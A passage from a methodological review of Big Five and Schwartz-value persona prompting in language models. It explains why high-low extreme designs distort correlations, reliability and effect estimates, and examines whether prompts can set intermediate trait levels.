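All ten personas score within 0.2 points of the intended end of the scale, but the baseline is rarely in the middle. For agreeableness, the low persona is 3.1 points from the baseline and the high persona only 0.8.

The check should cover the other traits too. The low-conscientiousness prompt also lowered GPT-4.1's agreeableness by 1.3 points and raised its neuroticism by 1.4, perhaps partly because the word "unsure" suggests anxiety as well as poor organisation. If this persona does worse at a task, low conscientiousness may not be the only reason.

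The last step is to give both personas and the baseline the same task. The difference between the high and low personas' results shows whether the contrast matters and in which direction. Comparing each persona with the baseline shows whether the high persona, the low persona or both caused the difference.

### Why researchers choose the extremes

A large contrast is easier to detect. Fitz and colleagues say they use only "extremely" in order to get the strongest response from the models. The statistical advantage is easy to calculate if the outcome changes in a straight line with the trait level x and every run has the same noise variance σ². The variance of the estimated slope is then:

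σ² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

A larger sum of squared distances in the denominator gives a more precise estimate. If N runs are split evenly between levels 1 and 5, each run is 2 away from the average level of 3, so each squared distance is 4 and the sum is 4N. If the runs are spread evenly over levels 1 to 5, the squared distances are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, so the sum is 2N. The five-level design therefore needs twice as many runs for the same precision. This advantage of using two levels depends on the relationship being a straight line, which two levels can't test.

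Comparing only high and low personas also requires fewer model replies. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied debates in which two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model try to agree on the answer to a multiple-choice question. They used 798 questions and ten combinations of models, and each debate had 12 turns, so each persona condition took 95,760 replies. They tested high and low levels of two traits, applied to either the strong or the weak side, for a total of eight conditions and about 770,000 replies. Testing nine levels of each trait would have taken about 3.4 million.

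Xu and colleagues' research question was also about direction. Without personas, the stronger model had less influence when it spoke last, and the group's accuracy fell. They asked whether a less agreeable model would hold its ground better. Influence is the percentage of questions on which the group chose a side's original answer, counting only questions where the two sides gave different answers before the debate and the group chose one of them.

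Xu and colleagues compared each persona condition with the baseline in 40 matched pairs, one for each combination of models and question set. Influence consistently shifted towards the less agreeable side, and accuracy improved most when only the strong model was made less agreeable. Extraversion had less systematic effects and mainly changed how much the agents wrote. The researchers treat the prompts as ways to change behaviour, not as tests of stable, human-like traits, so their conclusion doesn't depend on whether a model has a personality. The results support using a disagreeable persona for a strong model that speaks last, but they can't show how disagreeable it should be, and a mildly disagreeable one might do just as well.

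The same contrast can also differ in size from one setting to another, even when its direction stays the same. Han and colleagues tested their personas in small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and conversations with someone upset. The extraverted persona wrote longer sentences than the introverted one in all four settings, but the gap was 3.4 words in small talk and 1.5 in the refund dispute.

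### How well simple prompts produce each extreme

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) tested whether short prompts could produce both ends of a trait. They built a test called TRAIT, which replaces self-ratings with choices in everyday situations. In one situation, a person who walks to clear their mind has started inviting friends, and the walks have become social instead of peaceful. The model chooses what the person should do from options that include going back to solo walks and keeping the social ones.

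The researchers used GPT-4 to expand 71 questionnaire items into 8,000 such questions. The questions cover the Big Five and the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism (manipulativeness), narcissism and psychopathy. Each has two answers typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it chooses a high-trait answer.

Four models then took the test with a high and a low persona for each trait. On average, their answers matched the persona's level of the trait 85.2% of the time. The rate was 95.2% for GPT-4, 88.3% for GPT-3.5, 83.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 73.3% for Llama 2 7B. The hardest personas to produce were high neuroticism (72.3%), high psychopathy (79.8%) and low conscientiousness. With a low-conscientiousness persona, Llama 2 still chose the conscientious answer 47% of the time.

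The table shows the percentage of high answers. The no-persona column is averaged over three prompt templates, which sometimes gave very different results.

| Model and persona | No persona | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, high psychopathy | 0.3 | 37.3 | 80.0 | 99.7 |
| GPT-3.5, low conscientiousness | 92.6 | 5.7 | 24.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3.5, low neuroticism | 36.4 | 9.1 | 23.8 | 59.7 |

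A high-psychopathy persona raises GPT-4's score with all three templates. The increase ranges from 37 to 99 points, so its size depends on the template as much as on the trait.

The last row shows why the baseline needs the same wording as the personas. With the third template, GPT-3.5 scored 59.2 on neuroticism with no persona, 59.7 with the low persona and 93.8 with the high persona. A study that compared only the high and low personas would have found a 34-point gap in the expected direction and missed that the low persona had almost no effect.

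In a separate check of eight models, most of them small, Lee and colleagues found that high and low prompts moved Big Five scores in the requested direction in 77.5% of cases on TRAIT, but in only 45% on the BFI and 40% on the IPIP-NEO. The models often refused to answer the two questionnaires, which may explain part of the difference. All these models are now old, and the later ones that Fitz and colleagues tested followed such prompts much more reliably. The result is still a reason to run the questionnaire check when using a small model.

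At a workshop in January 2026, Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, reported how six somewhat newer models responded to a minimal prompt such as "You have Low Agreeableness." Each model answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times for each of the ten personas, which gave 6,000 runs. Averaging their results over the six models gives:

| Trait | Low persona: average (range) | High persona: average (range) |
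|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.56 (1.72–3.83) | 4.69 (4.28–4.93) |
| Conscientiousness | 1.91 (1.00–3.36) | 4.78 (4.38–5.00) |
| Extraversion | 1.51 (1.15–2.19) | 4.72 (4.32–5.00) |
| Agreeableness | 2.01 (1.21–3.39) | 4.85 (4.42–5.00) |
| Neuroticism | 1.53 (1.00–2.07) | 4.65 (3.86–4.98) |

The high personas scored an average of 0.26 points below the top of the scale, while the low ones scored an average of 0.90 points above the bottom. Claude 3 Haiku did worst, and its "low" personas for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness all scored above the midpoint. GPT-4o mini came close to the target on almost everything except low openness.

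Kao and Volkova also looked for individual items that contradicted the persona. For a low persona, they counted a response as a contradiction if it scored 3 or more after reverse-scoring. Gemma 2's low-agreeableness persona contradicted its trait on "Insult people" in all 100 runs, even though its average score was a near-perfect 1.33. Nine items at 1 and one at 4.3 would produce that average. Low-openness personas also kept claiming to be quick to understand things or to have a rich vocabulary. The model can adopt most of a trait and leave out one part, so a researcher studying rudeness who relied on the average score would choose the wrong persona.

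Kao and Volkova attribute these failures to a tendency to give socially desirable answers. That explanation fits the insult and vocabulary items but not neuroticism, where the low end is the flattering one and the models still missed it by more than they missed the high end. Response bias could contribute if the scale is unbalanced. The study has no baseline without a persona, so its scores don't measure how far each prompt moved the model. In these models, the high persona always scores above the low persona on a trait, but the gap varies too much to treat "high versus low" as the same treatment in each model.

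### Low conscientiousness and benchmark scores

Fitz and colleagues then tested whether their personas changed performance on standard benchmarks. They put the persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The tests included MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and ETHICS (moral judgements). In another test, they told the model its answer was wrong and recorded whether it backed down.

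Low conscientiousness had the largest effect, lowering the scores of GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick by 20–40 percentage points on safety benchmarks and substantially on MMLU. High conscientiousness had much smaller effects. On questions about moral duties, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 3.5 points and Llama 3 70B's by 6.9, but slightly lowered Llama 4's. Most of the gap between the two personas therefore comes from the drop under low conscientiousness.

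The researchers repeated the comparison with changes to the prompt's tone, the order of its adjectives, the closing instruction and the sampling temperature. Averaged over these variations, the results were:

| Measure | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, correct | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| ETHICS (everyday morality), correct | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| MMLU, correct | 86.2% | 82.2% |
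| Admitted a mistake when challenged | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The direction of the effect stayed the same across these variations, which is good evidence that the contrast has a real effect on these tests. The size is much less certain. For MMLU, a worked example in the paper's text gives a gap of 14.6 points and an effect size (the gap divided by the typical spread of scores) of 1.78, but the results table gives 4.0 points and 0.95.

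The lower scores are also hard to interpret. Telling a model to respond as someone extremely careless and negligent is close to requesting wrong answers, so the model may answer incorrectly even when it could answer correctly. Fitz and colleagues raise this possibility. They also count lower accuracy on WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, as a decline in safety, though a model that answers fewer of those questions correctly is arguably less dangerous.

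Another of their results suggests that the questionnaire score doesn't drive the effect. They tested a persona with low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. Llama 3 70B scored 1.15 on conscientiousness with this persona and 1.02 with the one that was only low in conscientiousness. Yet the combined persona lowered its MMLU score by less than 3 points, while the simpler one caused a substantial drop. If two personas with nearly the same conscientiousness score can have such different effects, that score alone can't predict the loss. It would be even less safe to estimate the effect for a model slightly below average in conscientiousness by interpolating between the two extremes.

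### Ten steered personas on six benchmarks

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* uses the standard set of ten personas and a baseline, but creates the personas by adjusting neurons inside each model instead of by prompting. The researchers first identified neurons that respond differently to text expressing a high or low level of a trait. Then, while the model answered benchmark questions, they strengthened the neurons for the level they wanted and suppressed the opposing ones. This avoids the effects of prompt wording, but the results may not apply to prompted personas.

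To measure reproducibility, they compared four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each persona and benchmark, they calculated the change in accuracy from baseline and the share of models whose change had the same sign as the average change. This share averaged about 0.98 on IFEval (instruction following) and 1.00 on BBH (reasoning tasks). On GPQA (expert science questions) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories), it was about 0.75, only slightly above chance, since four models with random effects would average up to about 0.69.

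The near-perfect figures are less informative about personality than they look. All ten personas improved IFEval scores, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, and all ten lowered BBH scores. Since high and low levels of the same trait moved the result in the same direction, much of the change probably comes from altering the neurons at all. Subtracting the low persona's accuracy from the high persona's removes any effect they share:

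| Trait | Average size of gap | Average gap (high minus low) | Cases that match the average direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 11.96 | +11.17 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | 11.70 | +10.42 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | 8.06 | +6.50 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 6.31 | +5.82 | 88.1% |
| Neuroticism | 4.00 | −1.86 | 57.1% |

The first two number columns are in percentage points, and a case is one model on one benchmark. The high persona reliably scores higher than the low one for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, but for neuroticism the direction is barely more consistent than chance. A positive gap shows only that the high persona beats the low one, not that it improves on the baseline. On BBH, every persona scores below the baseline.

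The researchers then compared the direction of the gaps with predictions from human psychology, such as better performance with high openness and worse performance with high neuroticism. The results matched the predictions in 14 of 19 comparisons (73.68%). If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, 14 or more matches would occur about 3% of the time. But the comparisons share models and benchmarks, so they aren't independent. High personas also outperformed low ones on most traits, so any theory that usually predicts better performance from high personas would match many of the results. The breakdown is also hard to follow because it reports seven matches on eight benchmarks for openness, but the study used only six benchmarks.

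This comparison could test at most whether the effects run in the same direction in models as in people. The human evidence consists largely of correlations among people with ordinary trait levels, such as one of about 0.35 between openness and intelligence. A gap of 11 points between two artificial extremes isn't on the same scale, so it can't show whether openness matters more or less in models than in people. The effects also depended on model size. Among five Qwen2.5 models, the effects on reasoning and mathematics were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion.

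## What is lost when a continuous trait becomes two extremes

A high-low design treats a continuous trait as if it had only two values. Researchers who use language models to study people's traits often do the same. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use a person's Big Five traits to predict what that person would prefer in a new situation. A model first scored each stated preference on every trait from 1 to 7. A preference for standing close to the stage at concerts, for example, got 7 for extraversion and 6 for openness. The researchers then labelled scores above 4 "high" and scores below 4 "low", and treated a 4 as unclear, so a 5 and a 7 got the same label. They name this as a limitation and plan to use the full scores in later work.

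Their results can't show how much information the labels lose, because they also generated the test questions from the labels. In the concert example, the correct answer scores 7 for extraversion and the three wrong answers score 2. The label "high" is enough to choose between 7 and 2, but it wouldn't help with a choice between 7 and 5. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only a trait label for the user and trait scores for the answers, it still got 97.75% of the questions right, compared with 99.25% when it saw the user's preferences.

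Researchers can reduce a trait to two levels by splitting existing scores, as Zhao and colleagues did, or by creating only extreme cases, as in a high-low design. Splitting usually makes the trait's relation to an outcome look weaker than it is, while using only extreme cases makes it look stronger.

### Splitting existing scores

The most common method is the median split, which divides a sample into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, set out the costs in 2002. If a trait and an outcome are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ, splitting the trait changes the correlation to:

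r = ρ × h / √(pq)

Here p and q are the proportions of people above and below the cut, and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. At the median, p and q are both 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the correlation shrinks by a factor of 0.798. A true correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.24, and the share of the outcome's variation that the trait explains falls from 9% to 5.7%. A cut further from the median shrinks the correlation more. If only the top 18% count as "high", a true correlation of 0.30 falls to about 0.20.

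This loss can change a study's conclusion. In a simulated sample of 50 people, MacCallum and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation of 0.30 (p = 0.03). After they split one variable at its median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant (p = 0.15). When they split both variables, it fell to 0.06.

Splitting two correlated traits into high and low groups can also make one of them appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Another simulation, with 100 people, used two traits with a correlation of 0.50. The first predicted the outcome well, and the second added nothing to the prediction. After both traits were split at the median, the second appeared to have its own effect (p = 0.02). The split had removed the differences in the first trait within each half of the sample, and the second trait still carried some of that information. Language models are especially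 prone to this problem because their scores on different traits often correlate more strongly than people's do.

Datasets that split a trait at different points are also hard to compare. *MIND READING OR MISREADING?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognise Big Five traits in three collections of text. About 51% of the essays in one collection count as high in conscientiousness, but only 18% of the Reddit posts in another, where the researchers deliberately set a strict cut. In the third collection, of Facebook updates, the cut falls at the peak of a skewed distribution, which means many cases labelled "low" are really weakly high. A model's accuracy could therefore differ between the collections even if it judged the traits equally well in all three.

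The researchers call two-level labels reductive but keep them to allow comparison with earlier studies. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, also wanted labels that matched older datasets, so they split the BFI scores of 226 students at the midpoint. The scores were so uneven that Harbison and Goel could analyse only three of the five traits.

In *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, Streiner (2002) accepts splitting a continuous variable only when it is highly skewed or has a nonlinear relation with the other variable. For example, if an outcome changes abruptly at a certain trait level, a split at that level describes the relation well. But a researcher needs the intermediate scores to find that level.

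### Using only extreme cases

In *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) examine studies that include only people with very high or very low scores. In an early example, published in 1900, Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent.

The effect on a correlation is easy to calculate if the outcome changes in a straight line with the trait and the error has the same variance at every trait level. With both variables in standard deviations, the outcome is y = ρx + e, and the error e has a variance of 1 − ρ². If the trait has a standard deviation of s in the chosen sample, the correlation in that sample is:

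r = ρs / √(ρ²s² + 1 − ρ²)

Suppose half the sample is two standard deviations above the average and the other half two below. Then s is 2, and a true correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.6 / √(0.36 + 0.91), or 0.53. The trait seems to explain 28% of the variation instead of 9%, although its effect on the outcome hasn't changed. The table compares several samples with the same underlying relation.

| Sample | Correlation |
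|---|---|
| Everyone, full scores | 0.30 |
| Everyone, after a median split | 0.24 |
| Top and bottom quarters, full scores | 0.39 |
| Half at −1 and half at +1 standard deviation | 0.30 |
| Half at −2 and half at +2 standard deviations | 0.53 |
| Half at −3 and half at +3 standard deviations | 0.69 |

Persona prompts can produce larger contrasts than two standard deviations either way. Fitz and colleagues' high and low personas for GPT-4.1 are about 4.4 human standard deviations apart on extraversion and 5.4 apart on agreeableness. These distances are approximate because the persona scores come from the IPIP-NEO and the human figures from the BFI. At these distances, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.57 for extraversion and 0.65 for agreeableness. Agreeableness would look more influential only because the prompts moved it by more human standard deviations.

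A correlation from a high-low design is therefore not comparable with one from a survey of people. The slope (the difference in the outcome divided by the difference in trait score) is a better basis for comparison because, under the same assumptions, it doesn't depend on how far apart the groups are. But the assumption of constant error may fail for personas. If extreme personas give more uniform results than moderate ones, the error shrinks and the correlation rises further.

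Preacher and colleagues endorse an earlier statistician's advice to use extreme groups to test whether a linear effect exists, but not to estimate its strength. They also warn that extreme groups increase statistical power only compared with an equally large sample from the full range, so a researcher who already has the middle scores gains nothing by discarding them. Persona experiments have one advantage over studies like Binet's, which compare groups of children who differ in many ways besides intelligence. In a persona experiment, the researcher assigns each model's persona, so a reliable difference in results must come from the prompts.

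### Reliability depends on the spread of respondents

Extreme personas also raise Cronbach's alpha. Suppose a scale has ten items, and each rating is the respondent's trait level plus an independent error with a variance of 1. If the trait has a variance of V across respondents, each item has a variance of V + 1 and the total score has a variance of 100V + 10. The formula for alpha then simplifies to:

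α = 10V / (10V + 1)

A high alpha across extreme personas is weak evidence that a questionnaire could distinguish moderate ones, because alpha rises with the variance between respondents even when the items are equally noisy. For example, alpha is 0.50 when respondents barely differ (a variance of 0.1) and 0.91 when the variance is 1. If half the respondents are at 1 and half at 5, the variance is 4 and alpha is 0.98.

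The reverse happens when all respondents are at the same extreme. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 copies of a 24-item personality questionnaire that GPT-4o had completed for an earlier study. For each copy, the models described a person who would answer that way, then answered the questionnaire as that person. The researchers repeated this after changing the answers to give every person the maximum neuroticism score.

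In Llama 3.1 70B, the change reduced the standard deviation of the neuroticism scores from 2.33 to 0.33 and alpha from 0.91 to 0.27. Every persona from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the maximum of 6, which leaves alpha undefined. The small model Llama 3.2 3B mostly failed to reach the maximum, so its scores stayed spread out and its alpha barely changed (0.87 to 0.86). Amidei and colleagues suggest that exaggerated traits may make personas answer inconsistently, but the smaller spread alone could explain the fall in alpha.

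### What else an extreme persona changes

Amidei and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what kind of people the models imagined. Each description had to include details such as gender, religion and political orientation, which the questionnaire doesn't cover. The researchers maximised neuroticism and, separately, psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The table shows the percentage of personas with progressive politics and with a non-binary gender.

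| Model | Progressive: original answers | Maximum neuroticism | Maximum psychoticism | Non-binary: original answers | Maximum neuroticism | Maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.6 | 48.1 | 97.7 | 29.2 | 39.7 | 88.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.7 | 20.8 | 75.7 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 96.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.5 | 18.6 | 38.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 50.4 | 69.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
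| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.4 | 82.4 | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Maximising psychoticism made the personas more progressive in every model, but the other changes varied by model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made almost everyone non-binary, while Llama 3.1 70B raised the share of men from 78% to 94% and the share of atheists from 2% to 80%. The researchers know of no evidence linking psychoticism with LGBTQ+ identity in people, and they warn that the models may be reproducing a harmful stereotype. Some other shifts, such as lower religiosity with higher psychoticism, match research on people.

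Questionnaire scores would not have revealed any of this. GPT-4o's average extraversion was 2.16 with the original answers and 2.17 with maximum psychoticism, and its neuroticism score hardly changed either. A researcher who checked only the other traits would conclude that the prompt had changed psychoticism alone. If these personas gave different answers about politics, the difference could come from the imagined person's background rather than from psychoticism.

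It isn't clear how far this applies to ordinary high-low prompts, which rarely have the model invent a background. The study also used models that are now old and tested no intermediate levels, so it doesn't show whether a moderate rise in psychoticism would produce a smaller shift or none. A partial safeguard is to give the high and low personas the same age, gender and other background details, which prevents the model from generating different ones.

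### The missing middle

Two levels of a trait aren't enough to determine the shape of its relation to an outcome, because many different curves pass through the same two points. The table gives four invented outcomes, such as accuracy on a test, at five levels of a trait.

| Outcome | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
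| Peak at the middle | 60 | 75 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 0 |
| Steady rise | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 20 |
| Change only at the top | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 |

A high-low design gives the same result for the first two outcomes, although moderate levels of the trait raise accuracy by 20 points in one of them. It also can't distinguish a steady rise from a change that happens only at the top level. If the change happens only at the top, interpolation would overestimate level 3 by 10 points. Testing more levels isn't enough if the analysis only fits a straight line, because the outcome that peaks in the middle has a slope of zero across all five levels. The researcher has to compare the averages at each level or add a squared term to the model.

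A baseline without a persona doesn't show what happens at moderate trait levels, because it is often far from the middle of the scale and also differs from both extremes in having no persona. For example, the steered personas all scored below the baseline on reasoning tasks. This could be because performance peaks at moderate trait levels or because altering the model's neurons generally lowers performance. Testing a persona with a moderate level of the trait would help distinguish these explanations.

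### Combinations of traits

A study that changes one trait at a time leaves out any effect that depends on two traits together. Suppose extraversion (E) and conscientiousness (C) are coded −1 for low, 0 for moderate and +1 for high:

outcome = b₀ + b₁E + b₂C + b₃EC

The last term, the interaction, would matter if, say, extraversion made a persona reckless only when conscientiousness was low. In the usual set of ten personas, C is 0 whenever E is −1 or +1, so the product EC is always 0 and b₃ can't be estimated, no matter how many times the same personas are run.

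Such interactions probably occur in language models, since in Fitz and colleagues' study a persona with three altered traits lost less accuracy on general knowledge than one altered only to be low in conscientiousness.

Zhao and colleagues evaluate all 32 combinations of high and low levels of five traits. This can show interactions between extremes, but it leaves out people with moderate levels of any trait. Five levels of each trait would allow 3,125 combinations.

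### Trade-offs among values

Reducing Schwartz values to high or low loses even more information, because the theory is about how people prioritize values relative to each other. Suppose one person scores 5.5 on benevolence and 4.5 on achievement, and another has the reverse scores. If every score above the PVQ's midpoint of 3.5 counts as "high", both people are high in both values. Under the theory, they should differ when choosing between helping a colleague and finishing their own work, but their labels are identical.

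If a study has only two average profiles, one from a high-power persona and one from a low-power persona, the correlation between any two values that change is +1 or −1. If achievement is 2 points higher in the high-power persona and conformity is 0.1 points lower, power correlates at +1 with achievement and −1 with conformity. Such correlations cannot test Schwartz's prediction that correlations decline gradually around the circle.

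The sizes of the changes are more useful, but they describe the circle from only one starting point. Rozen and colleagues avoided this limit by placing personas all around the circle.

### Variation within one person

A fixed high or low persona also leaves out how much a person varies from one situation to another. Psychologists call the stable part of a person's behaviour a trait and its expression at a particular moment a state. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which stable differences between people typically account for 20–40% of the variation in how they express the Big Five, and the rest is variation within the same person.

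With percentages like these, even quite different people overlap in how they act. Suppose one person is one standard deviation above average in extraversion and another is one below, and that how extraverted each acts from moment to moment follows a bell curve. If we pick a random moment for each person, the introvert will be acting more extraverted than the extravert between 12% and 24% of the time. Two personas never overlap in this way if one always scores near 5 and the other near 1.

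In their own study, from January 2026, Harry and colleagues analysed 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, who had each posted in at least three different communities. They extracted psychological cues from each post with two methods, one based on word lists and the other on GPT-4o. GPT-4o then used the cues to fill in questionnaires as the author of the post, which gave scores for 26 traits, values, motives and attitudes to risk. The researchers calculated the share of variation that comes from stable differences between users:

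ICC = trait variance / (trait variance + state variance + error variance)

Differences between users accounted for an average of 26% of the variation with the word lists and 28% with GPT-4o's cues, leaving 74% and 72% within users. The paper concludes that a person's state matters two to three times as much as their traits.

The 74% figure is not a good estimate of how much people really change between situations, because it combines state variance with measurement error. The error may be large, since the two methods' scores for the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06. The researchers also acknowledge that chance variation in users' averages inflates the between-person share. With just three posts per user, posts containing only noise with variance σ² would give averages with variance σ²/3. If the calculation doesn't correct for this, the between-person share would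 appear to be (σ²/3) / (σ²/3 + σ²), or 25%, and the word-list results range from 25% to 27%.

Comparing communities gives better evidence that context matters. With both methods, posts in forums about suicide and depression scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general forum, and posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement. These results fit the idea that people express different traits and values in different communities, but don't establish how large the effect is.

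Harry and colleagues also told three language models to answer 127 questions as people with six different profiles. Answers given with different profiles resembled each other more than they resembled answers given with no profile. The researchers infer that adding a persona changes a model's answers, but that which persona is used makes little difference. The profiles were much closer together than high-low personas are, with extraversion scores between 2.6 and 3.7, so a model that gives distinct answers under extreme prompts may not do so under realistic ones. However, the similarity measure compares the overall meaning of two answers and may miss differences in tone.

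### When two levels are enough

Testing only the two extremes is harmless when the conclusion is only about those two personas. A developer who wants to know whether a very disagreeable debating agent does better than a very agreeable one can compare them directly. Two levels are enough to show that the extremes differ and in which direction. A finding of no difference is riskier, because the extremes can score the same even when moderate levels score higher. Any claim about a typical person, or about how much a trait matters compared with other traits, requires testing more levels.

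Adding a middle level costs little if most runs stay at the extremes. With 500 runs, a researcher could use 200 at the low level, 100 in the middle and 200 at the high level. Matching the precision of a two-level design for the slope then takes 25% more runs. To test for a curve, the researcher subtracts the average of the two extremes from the result in the middle:

d = ȳ(middle) − [ȳ(low) + ȳ(high)] / 2

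If individual runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, d has a standard error of about 1.1, so the study would usually detect a departure of 3 points or more from a straight line. If it finds one, testing levels 2 and 4 as well would show more of the curve's shape.

The usual ten personas can also form part of a design that tests for interactions between traits. The researcher adds one persona that is moderate on all five traits and the 16 personas that are extreme on all five and high on an even number of them. These 27 prompts are enough to estimate the slope and curvature for each trait and the interaction between each pair, provided that interactions among three or more traits are negligible. Both designs work only if the model produces a moderate level of a trait when prompted for one, so the questionnaire check has to include the middle personas too.

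## Whether prompts can set a model to a middle level of a trait

A model that simulates ordinary people has to produce moderate trait scores on request. Prompts can sometimes do this roughly. When Fitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for medium conscientiousness, it scored about 3. Making a model slightly extraverted is harder than making it very extraverted. Researchers have tried using verbal qualifiers, numbers and changes inside the model.

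### Nine levels from 104 adjectives

Serapio-García and colleagues turned their list of 104 adjectives into nine levels for each trait. For one pair of extraversion adjectives, the levels are:

| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | extremely silent |
| 2 | very silent |
| 3 | silent |
| 4 | a bit silent |
| 5 | neither silent nor talkative |
| 6 | a bit talkative |
| 7 | talkative |
| 8 | very talkative |
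| 9 | extremely talkative |

Each prompt sets one trait by applying the same qualifier to several adjectives, and it doesn't mention the other four traits. The level 4 prompt for extraversion, for example, describes someone who is a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent and a bit timid. The researchers combined the 45 descriptions (nine levels for each of five traits) with their 50 biographies, and each model completed the IPIP-NEO once for each of the 2,250 resulting prompts.

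They used two measures of success. Spearman's rank correlation tests whether higher requested levels led to higher scores. The shift is the median score at level 9 minus the median score at level 1, and it can't exceed 4 points. These are the averages over the five traits:

| Model | Rank correlation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.94 | 2.01 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.97 | 3.02 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.98 | 3.15 |
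| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 3.67 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.94 | 2.73 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 3.14 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.90 | 2.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 3.54 |

The rank correlation is at least 0.80, which the researchers describe as very strong, in 11 of the 12 models. But a model could reach 0.80 even if qualifiers such as "very" and "a bit" had no effect on its scores. If its scores depended only on whether the prompt contained low adjectives, high adjectives or "neither", and varied at random within each of those three groups, the rank correlation would still be about 0.83. If the scores within each group were identical, it would be 0.91. Eight of the models exceed 0.91, so their scores must also depend on the qualifiers.

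A real person has some level of every trait, so simulating one means setting all five at once. Serapio-García and colleagues tested this with the 32 combinations of "extremely low" and "extremely high". Control was weaker than when prompts set one trait at a time. The average shift fell from 3.67 to 2.53 in Flan-PaLM 540B and from 2.01 to 0.62 in Flan-PaLM 8B. In the smaller model, median agreeableness was 2.88 when the prompt asked for an extremely disagreeable person and 3.52 when it asked for an extremely agreeable one. The experiment used only the two most extreme levels, so it doesn't show whether a model can combine, say, slightly high extraversion with slightly low neuroticism.

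### Correct order and correct spacing

Serapio-García and colleagues chose a rank correlation because their nine levels have an order but no fixed distances. The gap between "a bit talkative" and "talkative" may differ from the gap between "very talkative" and "extremely talkative". A researcher who wants a persona that scores 3.5 needs to know these distances as well as the order, but the paper's tables give median scores only for levels 1 and 9, and it presents the levels in between as plots.

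Here is an invented model that gets the order exactly right:

| Target | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| 4.5 | 4.7 | +0.2 |
| 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |

The rank correlation is 1 because every higher target gives a higher score. Yet eight of the model's nine scores are near the top or bottom of the scale. Pearson's correlation is still 0.94, even though it is sensitive to the distances between scores. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.57 points.

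The reason correlations miss this is clear when the squared error is split into parts. If the targets x and the scores y have standard deviations s_x and s_y and a Pearson correlation of r, then:

mean squared error = (ȳ − x̄)² + (s_y − s_x)² + 2 s_x s_y (1 − r)

The first term is the error from scores that are too high or too low on average, and the second is the error from scores that are too spread out or too close together. Neither depends on the correlation. A model whose scores rose in a straight line from 2.6 to 3.4 as the targets rose from 1 to 5 would have a correlation of 1 and an error of 1.03 points, almost twice that of the two-valued model.

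In some real models, scores tend to rise with the prompted level but cover too little of the scale. Mistral 7B Instruct has a rank correlation of 0.80, but its scores change by less than a point across all nine levels. For openness in GPT-4o mini, the rank correlation is 0.97 and the median scores run from 1.10 to 3.38, so the prompt for extremely high openness produces a persona only slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

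### Five intensities and the traits that move together

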